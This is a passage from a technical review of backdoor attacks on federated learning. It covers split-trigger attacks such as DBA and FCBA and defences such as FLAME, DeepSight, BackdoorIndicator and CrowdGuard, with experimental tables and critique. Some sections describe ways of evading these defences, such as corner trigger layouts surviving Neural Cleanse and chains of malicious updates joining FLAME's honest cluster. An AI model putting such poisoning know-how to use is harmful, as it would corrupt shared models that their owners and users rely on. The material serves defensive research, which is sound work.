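Hao and colleagues' triggers may work without any poisoning, and the same doubt applies to adaptive triggers. Dao and colleagues found success rates of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before the attacker had poisoned anything, because the model already responded to the triggers as features of the target class. In their tests of IBA, another attack with adaptive triggers, Multi-Krum caught 81.8% of the malicious updates, but the attack still succeeded 100% of the time. Mirage might benefit from the same effect, since its triggers are designed to imitate the target class, and Li and colleagues compare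 a one-shot version to adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool an ordinary model. They do not report how well the triggers worked on the clean model at round 2,000. Mirage's 92.30% against Multi-Krum could therefore come from malicious updates that the filter accepted, from triggers that would have fooled the model anyway, or from both.

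## Splitting one trigger among several clients

The three-attacker experiments did not include a comparison in which the same clients all plant one backdoor. Researchers did make that comparison for the split-trigger attack, but only six years after the attack appeared. Until then, researchers credited splitting the trigger with an advantage that came mostly from having more malicious clients.

### The distributed backdoor attack

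Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *DBA*, cut a small white pattern into four pieces and gave one piece to each of four malicious clients. In this distributed backdoor attack (DBA), each update was meant to carry only a fragment of the backdoor and so look less unusual, while the server's averaging would combine the fragments. They compared it with an attack by a single malicious client that trained on the whole pattern. The tests used three image datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet) and a set of loan records, for which three clients shared the trigger.

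"DBA: Distributed Backdoor Attacks against Federated Learning" claims that splitting the trigger among several clients makes the attack stronger, more persistent and stealthier than using a single malicious client. When the malicious clients took part in every round, DBA's attack success rate (ASR) was always higher than the single client's. When each malicious client instead sent one scaled-up update, DBA still had an ASR of 89% on MNIST 50 rounds later, against 21% for the single client. DBA also got past two defences that largely stopped the single client.

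To make the comparison fair, Xie and colleagues kept the total number of trigger pixels in the training images nearly equal, but they did not equalise the number of attacking clients. In the every-round setting, DBA supplied four of the ten image-model updates and the single client supplied one. Since each piece of the trigger had a quarter of the pixels, DBA also used about four times as many triggered images to match the pixel total.

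In a fairer test in an appendix, the single client also attacked four times, with a quarter as many triggered examples each time. DBA did better on MNIST and the loan records, but the single client did better on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. In a variant that divided the client's dataset into quarters instead, DBA lasted longer. Xie and colleagues considered this comparison not totally fair, because one client got four chances to attack while each DBA client got one. But an adversary who controls four clients has four chances whether or not they split the trigger.

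### What RFA and FoolsGold measured

One of the two defences was RFA, short for robust federated aggregation, which replaces the average of the updates with their geometric median. This is the point $v$ that minimises the total distance to the updates:

$$v^* = \arg\min_v \sum_i p_i \lVert v - \Delta_i \rVert$$

Here $p_i$ is the weight of client $i$. The ordinary average minimises the sum of squared distances, so a distant update has a large effect on it. The geometric median uses plain distances. Unless it coincides with one of the updates, it satisfies

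$$\sum_i p_i\,\frac{\Delta_i - v^*}{\lVert \Delta_i - v^* \rVert} = 0$$

Each term in this sum has length $p_i$, however far away the update is. Scaling up a client's update therefore does not increase its pull on the median. The server approximates the median by repeatedly averaging the updates, giving less weight to those farther from its current estimate. In the DBA experiments, this took about four repetitions.

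Against RFA on Tiny-ImageNet, the single-client attack failed for at least 80 rounds while DBA succeeded. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the DBA updates being closer to the median. On MNIST, for example, the DBA updates were between 1.03 and 1.48 from the median on average, compared with 2.57 for the single client's. But four clients out of ten also shift the median towards themselves much more than one does, which by itself shortens the distance.

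The formula suggests that splitting may even weaken the attack here. Four malicious clients that all pull in the same direction have four times the pull of one client, but only twice the pull if their different pieces of the trigger lead them to pull at right angles to one another. Xie and colleagues could not have seen this because they had no run in which four clients all used the complete trigger.

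The FoolsGold results have the same problem, and Xie and colleagues come close to saying so. On CIFAR-10, FoolsGold reduced the average weights of three of the four DBA clients to between 0.26 and 0.37, apparently because their shared target class made their updates look alike. Yet the four clients had a combined weight of 1.82, against 0.79 for the single client, and Xie and colleagues attribute DBA's success to this larger total.

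On MNIST, FoolsGold gave all four DBA clients almost full weight. By round 30, DBA had reached 91.55% and the single client 2.91%. The split may have helped here, since using different pieces of the trigger could have made the clients look less alike. Or FoolsGold may have missed them for another reason, such as differences in their data. Distinguishing these explanations would require a run in which four clients all use the same complete trigger.

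Later papers agree that splitting a trigger makes the attack stealthier, but disagree about how it affects the attack's strength. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* describes DBA as more successful than a single-trigger attack, while *Unveiling Hidden Threats* (2025) says that splitting dilutes the attack.

### Equal numbers of attackers

The benchmark by Dao and colleagues is one of the few to test a split trigger and a complete one against the same defences with the same number of malicious clients, in this case ten. The server picked clients at random. The table compares the two triggers on CIFAR-10, with the benchmark's fixed trigger as the complete one. "Flagged" is the detection rate.

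| Defence | ASR, complete trigger | ASR, split trigger | Flagged, complete | Flagged, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 37.8% | – | – |
| RFA | 81.0% | 61.6% | – | – |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 22.6% | – | – |
| FLAME | 84.2% | 49.6% | 11.5% | 35.6% |
| DeepSight | 68.2% | 24.3% | 10.4% | 16.6% |
| RFLBAT | 39.0% | 16.7% | 36.2% | 37.9% |
| Multi-Krum | 12.2% | 3.4% | 83.0% | 83.7% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 81.6% | 2.1% | 66.6% | 100.0% |

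The split trigger did worse than the complete trigger against 12 of the 13 defences in the benchmark, and also with no defence. The filters in the table flagged split updates at least as often as complete ones, contrary to the claim that splitting makes the attack stealthier. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, the split trigger's success rate without a defence was 0.2%, compared with 65.2% for the complete trigger.

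Dao and colleagues blame random sampling. Xie and colleagues had all the pieces arrive together in every round, and the benchmark's split attack also became stronger and more durable when they did. However, each split client trained on a smaller pattern than each complete-trigger client, so the benchmark does not isolate the effect of splitting either.

*Full Combination Backdoor Attack*, or FCBA, changes both the trigger pieces and the number of clients. Liu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024), cut the trigger into four parts and gave each malicious client a different combination of one, two or three of them, which requires $2^4 - 2 = 14$ malicious clients. The backdoor lasted longer than DBA's. After 120 rounds without attacks, FCBA's ASR was 99.52% on MNIST, 79.52% on CIFAR-10 and 57.78% on traffic signs, against 64.64%, 70.72% and 0.95% for DBA. But DBA had only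 four malicious clients, so these figures do not show how much of the difference came from the combinations.

### The missing comparison

Lian, Zeng and Wang examined 19 attack studies for their 2026 review, *SoK*, and found none that separated the two effects by comparing a split trigger with a complete one planted by the same clients. Twelve of the studies did not measure how long the backdoor survived once only honest clients were training, although persistence is one of the main advantages that researchers claim for these attacks.

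They also examined 15 papers that use DBA as a standard test, 11 of them about defences. Four, including the FLAME and DeepSight papers, do not report how many clients ran the attack. None checks whether individual pieces of the trigger still work after the defence. The 15 papers are not a complete survey, but they come from major security and machine-learning conferences.

Lian and colleagues then ran the missing comparison in 875 training runs. Each run belonged to a matched group with the same clients, data and order of selection. The main arrangements were one malicious client with the complete trigger, four with the complete trigger, and four with one piece each. Comparing the first two arrangements shows the effect of adding attackers, while comparing the last two shows the effect of splitting the trigger.

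The two groups of four clients can't be matched on both triggered images and trigger pixels. With the same number of triggered images, the split group uses a quarter of the trigger pixels, so it needs about four times as many images to match the other group's pixels. Lian and colleagues mainly matched images and updates, and ran a separate control that matched pixels.

In the main setting, the server picked ten of 100 clients at random for 200 rounds, and the malicious clients did not scale their updates. Honest clients then trained alone for another 100 rounds. These are the average success rates on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and the pieces close together, as in the original attack:

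| Malicious clients | End of attack | 100 rounds later |
|---|---|---|
| One, complete trigger | 51.5% | 17.2% |
| Four, complete trigger | 87.0% | 53.2% |
| Four, one piece each | 86.4% | 43.6% |
| Four, two overlapping pieces each | 88.4% | 56.6% |

The four clients do just as well without splitting the trigger (second row), and their backdoor lasts longer. Earlier researchers compared only the first and third rows, which makes splitting appear to add 35 points. Overlapping pieces restore the durability lost by splitting, which gives some support to the idea behind FCBA.

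Adding attackers raised the ASR in every repeated run, by 7.5 to 83.4 points on average depending on the setting. The 83.4-point gain came from comparing 14 attackers with one. With four attackers, the largest average gain was 64.6 points.

Lian and colleagues also recreated the setting with scaled updates on CIFAR-10. A hundred rounds after the last attack, the split trigger was 8.5 points ahead of a single client that had attacked once, which reproduced DBA's reported advantage. But the advantage came from attacking four times. Four clients with the complete trigger were 22.8 points ahead of that single client, and a single client that attacked four times came within 6.1 points of those four clients.

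With 14 clients, the attack did better in every run when each client had a different combination of trigger pieces, as in FCBA, than when all of them had the complete trigger. The average gain was between 0.2 and 9.1 points. Increasing the number of clients from one to 14 in the same settings produced a gain of 48.7 to 83.4 points.

These experiments also cast doubt on random sampling as the main reason splitting fails. When Lian and colleagues made all four malicious clients take part in every round, the split trigger matched the complete one on CIFAR-10 at the end of the attack, but 100 rounds later it was six to eight points behind. Sending the pieces together narrowed the gap but did not give splitting an advantage.

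### Where the pieces sit

When both attacks had comparable tuning, splitting the trigger changed the ASR by between −16.5 and +18.5 points on average. Whether it helped or hurt depended largely on the distance between the pieces. The table gives the split trigger's ASR minus the complete trigger's, in percentage points, at the end of the attack and 100 rounds later.

| Dataset and model | Pieces close together | Pieces in the four corners |
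|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −0.6, then −9.6 | +7.1, then +16.6 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | −5.7, then −16.5 | +5.8, then +10.0 |
| CIFAR-10 in greyscale, ResNet-18 | −1.2, then −7.0 | +6.8, then +18.5 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | −1.2, then −1.3 | +1.5, then +2.6 |

On CIFAR-10 with the ResNet-18, moving the pieces to the corners hardly changed the complete trigger's result but raised the split trigger's by 28.5 points after 100 rounds. In the control that matched pixels, the corner split was 29 points ahead. So splitting can have an effect of its own, though not in the layout most researchers have used.

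The range leaves out some much worse results on small convolutional networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The split trigger initially trailed the complete trigger there by up to 56.1 points. Lian and colleagues had trained the malicious clients for a length of time that suited the complete trigger, and the split backdoor often failed to form in that time. When each attack used its best training length, the split trigger was slightly ahead. They did not repeat this adjustment for the corner layout, where the split trigger trailed by about 63 points on the same networks.

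The corner result also contradicts the original DBA paper, in which Xie and colleagues found that pieces in the four corners did badly on all three image datasets. They suggested that the model could not connect parts so far apart. They used scaled updates, whereas Lian and colleagues tested the corners only with unscaled ones, so the layout may work in one kind of attack and not the other. Moving the pieces to the corners also puts them both farther apart and at the edge of the image, so it is unclear which change matters.

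Lian and colleagues call the corner experiments exploratory because they added them after seeing the main results. Each setting was repeated only five times. If splitting made no difference, all five repetitions would still agree in direction 6.25% of the time, so even a unanimous result is not strong evidence by itself. The results agree in direction across several datasets and two architectures, which strengthens the evidence, but the tests are not independent because they share clients and methods. All the triggers were image patches, so the findings may not hold for triggers that adapt to the model.

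### What the filters accepted

Lian and colleagues recorded how many malicious updates each filter accepted, which most of the studies above do not report. One of the filters was FLTrust, which gives the server a small clean dataset of its own. The server trains on it to produce a reference update $\Delta_0$ and compares each client's update with that:

$$s_i = \max\bigl(0, \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_0)\bigr), \qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i}\sum_i s_i\,\frac{\lVert \Delta_0 \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert}\,\Delta_i$$

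FLTrust gives any update that points away from the reference a trust score $s_i$ of zero, which excludes it from the average. It rescales the other updates to the length of the reference and averages them in proportion to their scores. Because it compares each update with the reference rather than with other clients' updates, it doesn't need a majority of honest clients, but it does need clean data that represents the task. Dao and colleagues object that a server holding such data contradicts the privacy premise of federated learning.

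These are the results on CIFAR-10 with the pieces close together:

| Defence | Accepted, complete trigger | Accepted, split trigger | ASR, complete | ASR, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 87.0% | 86.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 5.2% | 3.6% | 9.4% | 3.0% |
| FLAME | 21.8% | 16.6% | 27.7% | 8.8% |
| FLTrust | 63.5% | 58.2% | 20.6% | 6.6% |

When the trigger was split among several clients, all three filters accepted slightly fewer malicious updates, and the attack success rate (ASR) fell by about two thirds in each case.

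That fall is too large for the acceptance rates to explain. FLTrust accepted only about 8% fewer split updates than complete ones, yet the backdoor worked less than a third as often. This is probably because every accepted update with the complete trigger trains the model on the same trigger, while the accepted split updates are divided among four pieces. Four clients, each with a one-in-ten chance of selection per round, submit about 80 updates over 200 rounds. At a 3.6% acceptance rate, Multi-Krum would accept about three of them, so at least one piece would never reach the model.

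The pattern in the acceptance rates is less consistent on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. FLAME accepted more split updates than complete ones, 23.1% against 19.6% on MNIST and 21.9% against 19.1% on Fashion-MNIST. This made little practical difference, because all three filters kept the ASR below 3% for both attacks. The split backdoor also often failed to form on the small networks used for these datasets, and a weaker backdoor is easier to hide.

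The acceptance rates depend heavily on the implementation. In the first version of the CIFAR-10 tests, the filters also processed the running statistics that some network layers keep about their inputs. After Lian and colleagues corrected this, FLTrust accepted about 60% of malicious updates, up from about 26%. The table uses the corrected runs.

The table is limited evidence about stealth for two reasons. Lian and colleagues did not test the filters against the corner layout, in which the split backdoor is strongest. Also, as in the tests with three independent attackers, two or more malicious clients would take part in the same round only about 5% of the time. Testing whether different pieces of the trigger help malicious clients avoid looking alike would require several of them in the same round and a filter such as FoolsGold, which the study did not include.

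### One trigger becomes several

Models trained by a split-trigger attack often respond to individual pieces of the trigger, even though the attack is meant to plant one backdoor. Lian and colleagues tested all 15 combinations of the four pieces on each model. The best single piece reached a median of 86% of the full trigger's attack success rate (ASR) after split training, compared with 19% after training on the complete trigger. A single piece achieved an ASR of at least 80% in 19 of the 60 split-trained models and in none of the 60 trained on the complete trigger.

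Xie and colleagues showed examples of handwritten digits whose classification changed when the whole trigger was added, but not when any single piece was. This can happen for particular images, but the backdoor did not depend on all four pieces in any of the models that Lian and colleagues trained.

This makes the attack similar to a multi-backdoor attack in which every trigger has the same target class. As in the last-layer example, such backdoors tend to strengthen one another, so the pieces can coexist and together push the model further towards the target class than any of them does alone. The 86% figure is for the best piece only, so the other three may have worked less well.

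It also means that a defence could remove the full trigger and leave a working piece behind. Lian and colleagues tested this with Neural Cleanse, which repairs a finished model instead of filtering updates. Neural Cleanse searches for a small change that turns clean images into a given class $y$. With a mask $m$ that selects pixels and a pattern $p$ that fills them in, it minimises

$$\ell\bigl(f((1-m)\odot x + m \odot p),\, y\bigr) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

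over a set of clean images $x$. The first term is the loss for class $y$, the symbol $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel, and the second term keeps the mask small. If a class needs an unusually small mask, the model probably has a backdoor for it. The defender then adds the recovered pattern to clean images, keeps their correct labels and trains the model to ignore it.

| Model and layout | Complete trigger, ASR before and after repair | Split trigger, ASR before and after repair | Best single piece after repair, split trigger |
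|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, close together | 87.0%, then 20.9% | 86.4%, then 11.7% | 4.2% |
| VGG-11, close together | 81.1%, then 27.7% | 75.4%, then 19.0% | 23.3% |
| ResNet-18, corners | 85.7%, then 35.4% | 92.7%, then 58.4% | 11.2% |

Lian and colleagues counted a model as losing the full trigger but keeping a strong piece if the full trigger's ASR was below 20% and a piece's ASR was 50% or more. No model met both conditions. On VGG-11, the best piece had a slightly higher ASR than the full trigger after the repair, but both were weak. The repair also lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 to 9.6 points. Two other repairs left the backdoors in place. One fine-tuned the model on 100 clean images, and the other removed some of the model's channels before doing the same.

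The split trigger in the corners resisted Neural Cleanse much better than the complete one. Its lead grew from about seven points before the repair to 23 points after it, and the final lead was at least 13 points in each of the five repetitions. The best single piece fell to 11.2%, so a surviving piece does not explain the difference. The repaired model still responded to the pieces in combination, perhaps because the search recovered a pattern that covered only some of them. Lian and colleagues do not identify the cause, and they tested only one configuration of the repair.

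## Filters that do not assume how many backdoors there are

A server can't know in advance how many backdoors a round will contain, and a split trigger can produce several working triggers when the attacker wanted only one. Four filters do not assume a number. FLAME groups similar updates and keeps only the group that contains most of the clients. DeepSight estimates how varied each client's training data were. BackdoorIndicator hides a test in the model before the server sends it out, and CrowdGuard has the clients inspect one another's models. FLAME and DeepSight appeared in 2022 with nearly perfect results, but later experiments have not confirmed those results.

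### FLAME and the majority cluster

If most clients are honest, the server needs to find only one group, however many groups the malicious clients form. Nguyen and colleagues built FLAME on this idea. In each round, the server takes four steps:

1. It computes the cosine distance $c_{ij}$ between every pair of the $n$ updates.
2. It runs a clustering method called HDBSCAN and accepts only the members of a single cluster, which must contain at least $n/2 + 1$ clients.
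3. It clips the accepted updates to the median length of all $n$ updates, including the rejected ones.
4. It averages the clipped updates and adds random noise to the new model.

If $A$ is the set of accepted updates and $L$ is their number, the new model is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i \in A} \min\!\left(1, \frac{S}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert}\right)\Delta_i + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

$$S = \operatorname{median}\bigl(\lVert \Delta_1 \rVert, \dots, \lVert \Delta_n \rVert\bigr), \qquad \sigma = \lambda S$$

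As long as most clients are honest, the median update length lies within the range of those from honest clients, even if the filter has rejected some honest clients by mistake.

HDBSCAN groups points that lie close together and labels the rest as outliers, without needing a preset number of clusters or maximum distance. With FLAME's settings, it first connects all the updates by the shortest possible network of links, then joins them into groups, starting with the shortest links. Any group with more than half the clients becomes a candidate. Two such groups must overlap, so the candidates are nested, and HDBSCAN picks the one with the most even density.

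Suppose ten clients send updates, so the cluster needs at least six members. Seven honest updates are linked at distances of 0.2. Two updates with backdoor A are 0.05 apart but 0.6 from the nearest honest one, and a single update with backdoor B is 0.5 from the nearest honest one. The two A updates join first, but they are too few to count as a cluster. The seven honest updates then form a cluster, which the A and B updates could join only at much larger distances. FLAME keeps the seven and rejects the other three.

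Planting more backdoors doesn't help the attacker against FLAME, because dividing the malicious clients makes each group smaller. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on the network-traffic task with 100 clients, 40 of them malicious. Each backdoor let one type of attack by the Mirai malware pass as normal traffic. Backdoor accuracy was 0% with one, two, four and eight backdoors. FLAME rejected every malicious update, and 95.2% of the updates it rejected were malicious, which matches 40 malicious clients and two honest ones. In a second test, each of the 40 malicious clients planted the same four backdoors, and FLAME again stopped them all.

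That is strong evidence that the filter avoids the fixed-cluster weakness, but the task was narrow. All the backdoors aimed to pass attack traffic off as normal, so none conflicted with another. Nguyen and colleagues also used stronger noise for network traffic, setting $\lambda$ to 0.01, compared with 0.001 for images and text.

### Where FLAME's protection comes from

An update can join a cluster through one close neighbour, however far it lies from the other members. Malicious updates with gradually stronger backdoors can therefore form a chain that connects to the honest group. This probably explains the earlier experiment with 80 malicious clients among 200, in which the filter caught none of them. Only about a third of the updates in the cluster it accepted were honest, so it rejected roughly 80 of the 120 honest clients.

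Clipping and noise still stopped the attack, even though two thirds of the averaged updates were malicious. Nguyen and colleagues measured each part's contribution in another test, where 40 of the 100 clients were malicious. Each cell gives backdoor accuracy, then clean accuracy.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Noise only | Filter and noise | Filter, clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100%, 100% | 0%, 80.5% | 0%, 100% |
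| 0.08 | 3.5%, 66.7% | 0%, 66.7% | 0%, 100% |
| 0.10 | 0%, 54.2% | 0%, 66.1% | 0%, 87.6% |

Noise alone removed the backdoor only at a level that nearly halved clean accuracy. With the filter and clipping, a tenth of that noise was enough. (The table has no row without noise, so the filter may have needed none.)

Nguyen and colleagues also offer a proof that enough noise makes the model "backdoor-free". It borrows from differential privacy, which limits how much a change in the training data can alter the probability of any result. For datasets $D_1$ and $D_2$, a randomised procedure $M$ and any set of results $R$, the requirement is

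$$\Pr[M(D_1) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D_2) \in R] + \delta, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

The argument is that a backdoor has had no effect if clean and poisoned data lead to nearly the same distribution of models. This requires a small $\varepsilon$, but FLAME uses 395 for network traffic, 3,705 for images and 4,191 for text. Even at 395, the bound allows a set of models to be about $10^{171}$ times as likely under one dataset as under the other, which is too loose to rule anything out. The evidence for FLAME therefore comes from its experiments.

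The basic version of FLAME slows training only slightly. In tests on six types of device with no attack, training needed 1.67 extra rounds on average to reach 99% of its usual accuracy. Running FLAME on encrypted shares is much slower. One round with 100 clients and the text model took about six hours.

FLAME's later results were much worse, even with a single backdoor. In the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, it missed most of the malicious updates that carried a fixed trigger, so handling multiple backdoors is probably not its main weakness.

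Differences in implementation may explain some of the gap. Nguyen and colleagues report that a team attacking federated graph networks claimed to have bypassed FLAME after implementing only its clustering step, and that the team later corrected the claim. The FLAME paper is also ambiguous about that step. It explains that an attacker can't change cosine distances by scaling its update, which is true of distances between the updates $\Delta_i$. But its algorithm computes distances between whole models, $w_t + \Delta_i$, and scaling $\Delta_i$ can change the direction of that sum.

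### DeepSight and the variety of a client's data

FLAME's majority rule can lead it to reject many honest clients. Rieger and colleagues tested FLAME, under its earlier name FLGuard, on text prediction, where each client's data came from one Reddit user. It accepted no malicious updates, but only 20.4% of those it rejected were malicious. With ten malicious clients in a round of 100, that means 49 rejections, 39 of them of honest clients. This is the most FLAME can reject, because it must keep at least 51 of 100 clients.

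Rieger and colleagues designed DeepSight to keep unusual but honest clients. They reasoned that a client planting a strong backdoor must train on many examples with the same few labels, and that this leaves traces in the model's output layer, which has one neuron per class. DeepSight takes three measurements. The first is how much client $k$'s training changed the bias $b$ and the weights $v_h$ of each output neuron $i$:

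$$E_{k,i} = |\Delta b_{k,i}| + \sum_h |\Delta v_{k,i,h}|, \qquad C_{k,i} = \frac{E_{k,i}^2}{\sum_j E_{k,j}^2}$$

Classes that occur often in the client's data tend to have a large $C_{k,i}$. Scaling the update does not change it, because the scaling factor cancels.

The second measurement counts the classes that changed substantially. With $P$ classes in total, it is

$$T_k = \#\Bigl\{\, i : C_{k,i} > \max\bigl(0.01, \tfrac{1}{P}\bigr)\cdot \max_j C_{k,j} \Bigr\}$$

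A low $T_k$ suggests that a few labels dominated the training data.

For the third, the server feeds $N = 20{,}000$ random inputs $s_m$ to the client's model $w_k$ and the shared model $w_t$, and compares the probabilities they give to each class:

$$D_{k,i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N} \frac{f_i(w_k, s_m)}{f_i(w_t, s_m)}$$

The inputs can be meaningless, because training on one label often raises that label's probability on inputs in general. The server can therefore do this without real data.

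DeepSight then decides which updates to keep:

1. It labels a client suspicious if $T_k$ is no more than half the median.
2. It runs HDBSCAN separately on the $C$ values, on the $D$ values and on the cosine distances between the output-layer biases. It does this three times for $D$, with new random inputs each time.
3. It gives each pair of clients a distance of 0 in every clustering that puts them together and 1 in every clustering that separates them. It averages these distances, with equal weight for the three kinds of measurement, and runs HDBSCAN on the result.
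4. It removes every cluster in which at least a third of the clients are suspicious.
5. It clips the remaining updates to the median length, as FLAME does, and averages them.

HDBSCAN can return any number of clusters, so several groups of honest clients can pass the filter, and each backdoor can have its own cluster. The vote in step 4 also corrects mistakes in individual suspicion labels. On traffic from a smart weather station, with three backdoors, the suspicion label alone caught only 68% of the malicious clients, but the full filter caught all of them because the clustering had grouped the missed clients with those the label had caught.

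### Several backdoors in one DeepSight update

An update that carries many backdoors can avoid being labeled suspicious because its training data are more varied. Rieger and colleagues tested this by having the malicious clients plant backdoors for several phases of the Mirai attack at once. The table gives the average backdoor accuracy across nine device types.

| Number of backdoors | No defence | Clipping only | Filter only | DeepSight |
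|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 87.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 80.3% | 56.2% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 48.2% | 31.2% | 41.5% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 41.7% | 13.9% | 30.4% | 0.3% |
| 13 | 43.9% | 11.5% | 42.9% | 1.1% |

The filter alone stopped a single backdoor completely but had little effect on three or more. The weather station was apparently one of the easier devices, since the filter caught every malicious client there even with three backdoors. Clipping alone worked better against three or more backdoors than against one, and the combination worked in all of these cases. It is unclear from the averages whether the two parts worked together on each device, or whether the filter protected some devices and clipping the others.

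Even without a defence, the attack became weaker as the number of backdoors grew. Rieger and colleagues attribute this to complex backdoors being harder to plant. But triggered data made up 65% of the malicious clients' training data in every case, so each backdoor had far fewer examples when there were 13 than when there was one. This could also explain the weaker attack, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

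In the main tests, with one backdoor, DeepSight reduced backdoor accuracy from 100% to 0% on both text prediction and network traffic without misjudging any client. Against malicious clients with gradually stronger backdoors, the arrangement that defeated FLAME's filter, it rejected 61 of the 80 malicious updates and no honest ones. When triggered data made up only 5% of the malicious clients' training data, the filter caught none of those clients, but clipping was enough to stop the attack.

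DeepSight took about six minutes per round for 100 copies of the 20-million-parameter text model. Nearly all of that time was spent processing the random inputs, which the server could do in parallel.

DeepSight did little against ordinary fixed triggers in the later tests on CIFAR-10, perhaps partly because there are so few classes. With ten classes, $T_k$ can only be a whole number from 1 to 10. If the typical honest client has data from a few classes and a $T_k$ of 4, a malicious client with a $T_k$ of 3 isn't labeled suspicious. The text model has about 50,000 output words, so $T_k$ has a much wider range for distinguishing a narrow dataset from a varied one.

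### BackdoorIndicator and the planted test

In *BackdoorIndicator* (Li and Dai, 2024), the server tests each client's model separately instead of comparing clients. Before sending out the shared model, the server trains it to give chosen labels to inputs unlike the normal data. When a client returns its model, the server checks how often the model still gives these labels. If its accuracy on these inputs is above a threshold for any class, the server flags the client and assumes that class is the attacker's target.

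The method depends on one backdoor preserving another. *Coward* (2025), which proposes a rival filter, reports that Li and Dai found a later backdoor can preserve an earlier one when both have the same target class. Ordinary training, by contrast, should erase the server's test from the model.

The last-layer calculation used earlier for interference shows why. Suppose the server has taught the model to label a test input with features $h_I$ as class $a$. A malicious client now trains on a triggered image with features $h_B$ and the same target. One gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the lead of $a$ over another class $c$ on the test input by

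$$\Delta(z_a - z_c) = \eta\,(1 - q_a + q_c)\,(h_I \cdot h_B)$$

where $q_a$ and $q_c$ are the probabilities that the model gives the two classes on the triggered image. The step strengthens the server's test, but only to the extent that the two inputs have features in common. BackdoorIndicator therefore presumes that the attacker's backdoor resembles the server's in both target and features.

A simple patch often meets the second condition, because triggered images and the server's test inputs both look unlike normal data to the model. Mirage's triggered images look like normal data, which is probably why that attack got past BackdoorIndicator.

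Since the server tests each model separately, attackers can't use one client's backdoor to hide another's. But two backdoors in the same update could each weaken the evidence of the other. If their targets are $a$ and $b$, training for $b$ pushes the test inputs labelled $a$ towards $b$, and vice versa. This follows from the formula, but it is unclear how large the effect would be in a full network.

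Honest clients can also trigger the alarm. The formula applies equally to an honest client with many ordinary images of class $a$, whose training strengthens the test for $a$ wherever the features overlap. *Coward* adds that networks tend to put unfamiliar inputs into arbitrary classes with high confidence, so a model may appear to have retained a test when it only matches the expected class by chance. *Coward* proposes a competing method, which may bias its criticism, but the benchmark by Dao and colleagues is consistent with that criticism, since most of the updates that BackdoorIndicator flagged in the A3FL test were honest.

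Li and Dai report consistently better results than earlier defences across many settings. Their method needs no data from clients, but the server has to do extra training and testing every round. Clean accuracy usually fell in the three-attacker tests on CIFAR-10.

*Coward* bases its test on collisions, a form of interference in which a new backdoor displaces an old one. One of the two backdoors belongs to the server, so this isn't a test against several attackers. None of the 2025 and 2026 filters covered here has a reported test against several attacker-planted backdoors at once.

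### CrowdGuard and inspection by other clients

The server has no real data to test a suspicious model on, but the clients do. *CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2024) therefore sends every client's model to all the others for inspection. A curious client could use this access to learn about other people's data, so the inspection runs inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that even the machine's owner can't look into. The server handles the models in the same kind of protected area.

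Each inspecting client $j$ runs its own examples through all the models and records the output of every layer. For model $m$, layer $l$ and example $x$, it measures the distance $d_{m,l}(x)$ between that model's output and the shared model's. It then compares this with the same distance for its own model, which it assumes to be clean:

$$r = \frac{d_{m,l}(x)}{d_{j,l}(x)}, \qquad u = \operatorname{sign}(r - 1)\,(r - 1)^2$$

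A model that has changed about as much as the client's own has $u$ near 0. Squaring makes large differences stand out. The client computes $u$ with both cosine and straight-line distances, and averages each version over the examples of each class. The attacker can keep a model's final answers normal on clean inputs, but Rieger, Krauß and colleagues argue that the attacker can't plant a backdoor without changing some of the intermediate layers.

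To decide which models to reject, the client proceeds as follows:

1. It uses principal component analysis to reduce the values for each model to a single number.
2. It compares the models above the median with those below it. If all the models are honest, both sides should be spread out in a similar way. The client applies statistical tests to the mean, the variance and the overall distribution, and also looks for outliers.
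3. If it finds a significant difference, it splits the models into two clusters and removes the smaller one.
4. It repeats the process on the remaining models until it finds no further difference or has removed almost half of them.

Step 3 uses two clusters, the same number that makes K-means filters vulnerable to several backdoors. The filter can avoid this weakness by repeating the tests and the split. If the first split removes backdoor A and leaves B among the honest models, the next round of tests can still find B. This works only if the honest models stay in the larger cluster each time.

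The clients then send their verdicts to the server. Malicious clients can lie, for example by inspecting models with manipulated data, so the server sorts the lists of verdicts into two clusters and keeps the larger one. It then adopts the most common list in that cluster. A simple vote on each model would be more fragile because, with 49 malicious clients among 100, two mistaken votes from honest clients could clear a malicious model.

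Rieger, Krauß and colleagues tested CrowdGuard against two backdoors with different triggers and target classes, using CIFAR-10 and 20 clients, nine of them malicious by default. This is the only multi-target attack in the four filters' own tests described here. In one version, every malicious client planted both backdoors. In the other, half planted one and half planted the other. CrowdGuard rejected all the malicious models and no honest ones in both versions.

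CrowdGuard also scored 100% in nearly every other experiment in the paper, including one with 49 malicious clients among 100, so it is impossible to tell whether two backdoors were any harder to catch than one. The test also stopped at two backdoors, and five or eight would have made a more convincing case for repeated splitting. CrowdGuard can remove at most nine of 20 models, and nine were malicious in this test, so removing a single honest model by mistake would have let a malicious one through.

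Inspecting 20 models took each client an average of 29.5 seconds inside the protected area, compared with 18.1 seconds on an ordinary processor. Communication is probably the larger burden, because every client has to receive every other client's model, which means almost 10,000 transfers per round with 100 clients. Rieger, Krauß and colleagues mainly have hospitals and similar institutions in mind, which can handle the traffic and provide the hardware. They also assume that the protected hardware is secure, although researchers have extracted data from such systems.

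Neither the three-attacker tests nor the split-trigger experiments by Lian and colleagues included CrowdGuard. It has fewer reported failures than FLAME or DeepSight partly because it has had fewer outside tests.

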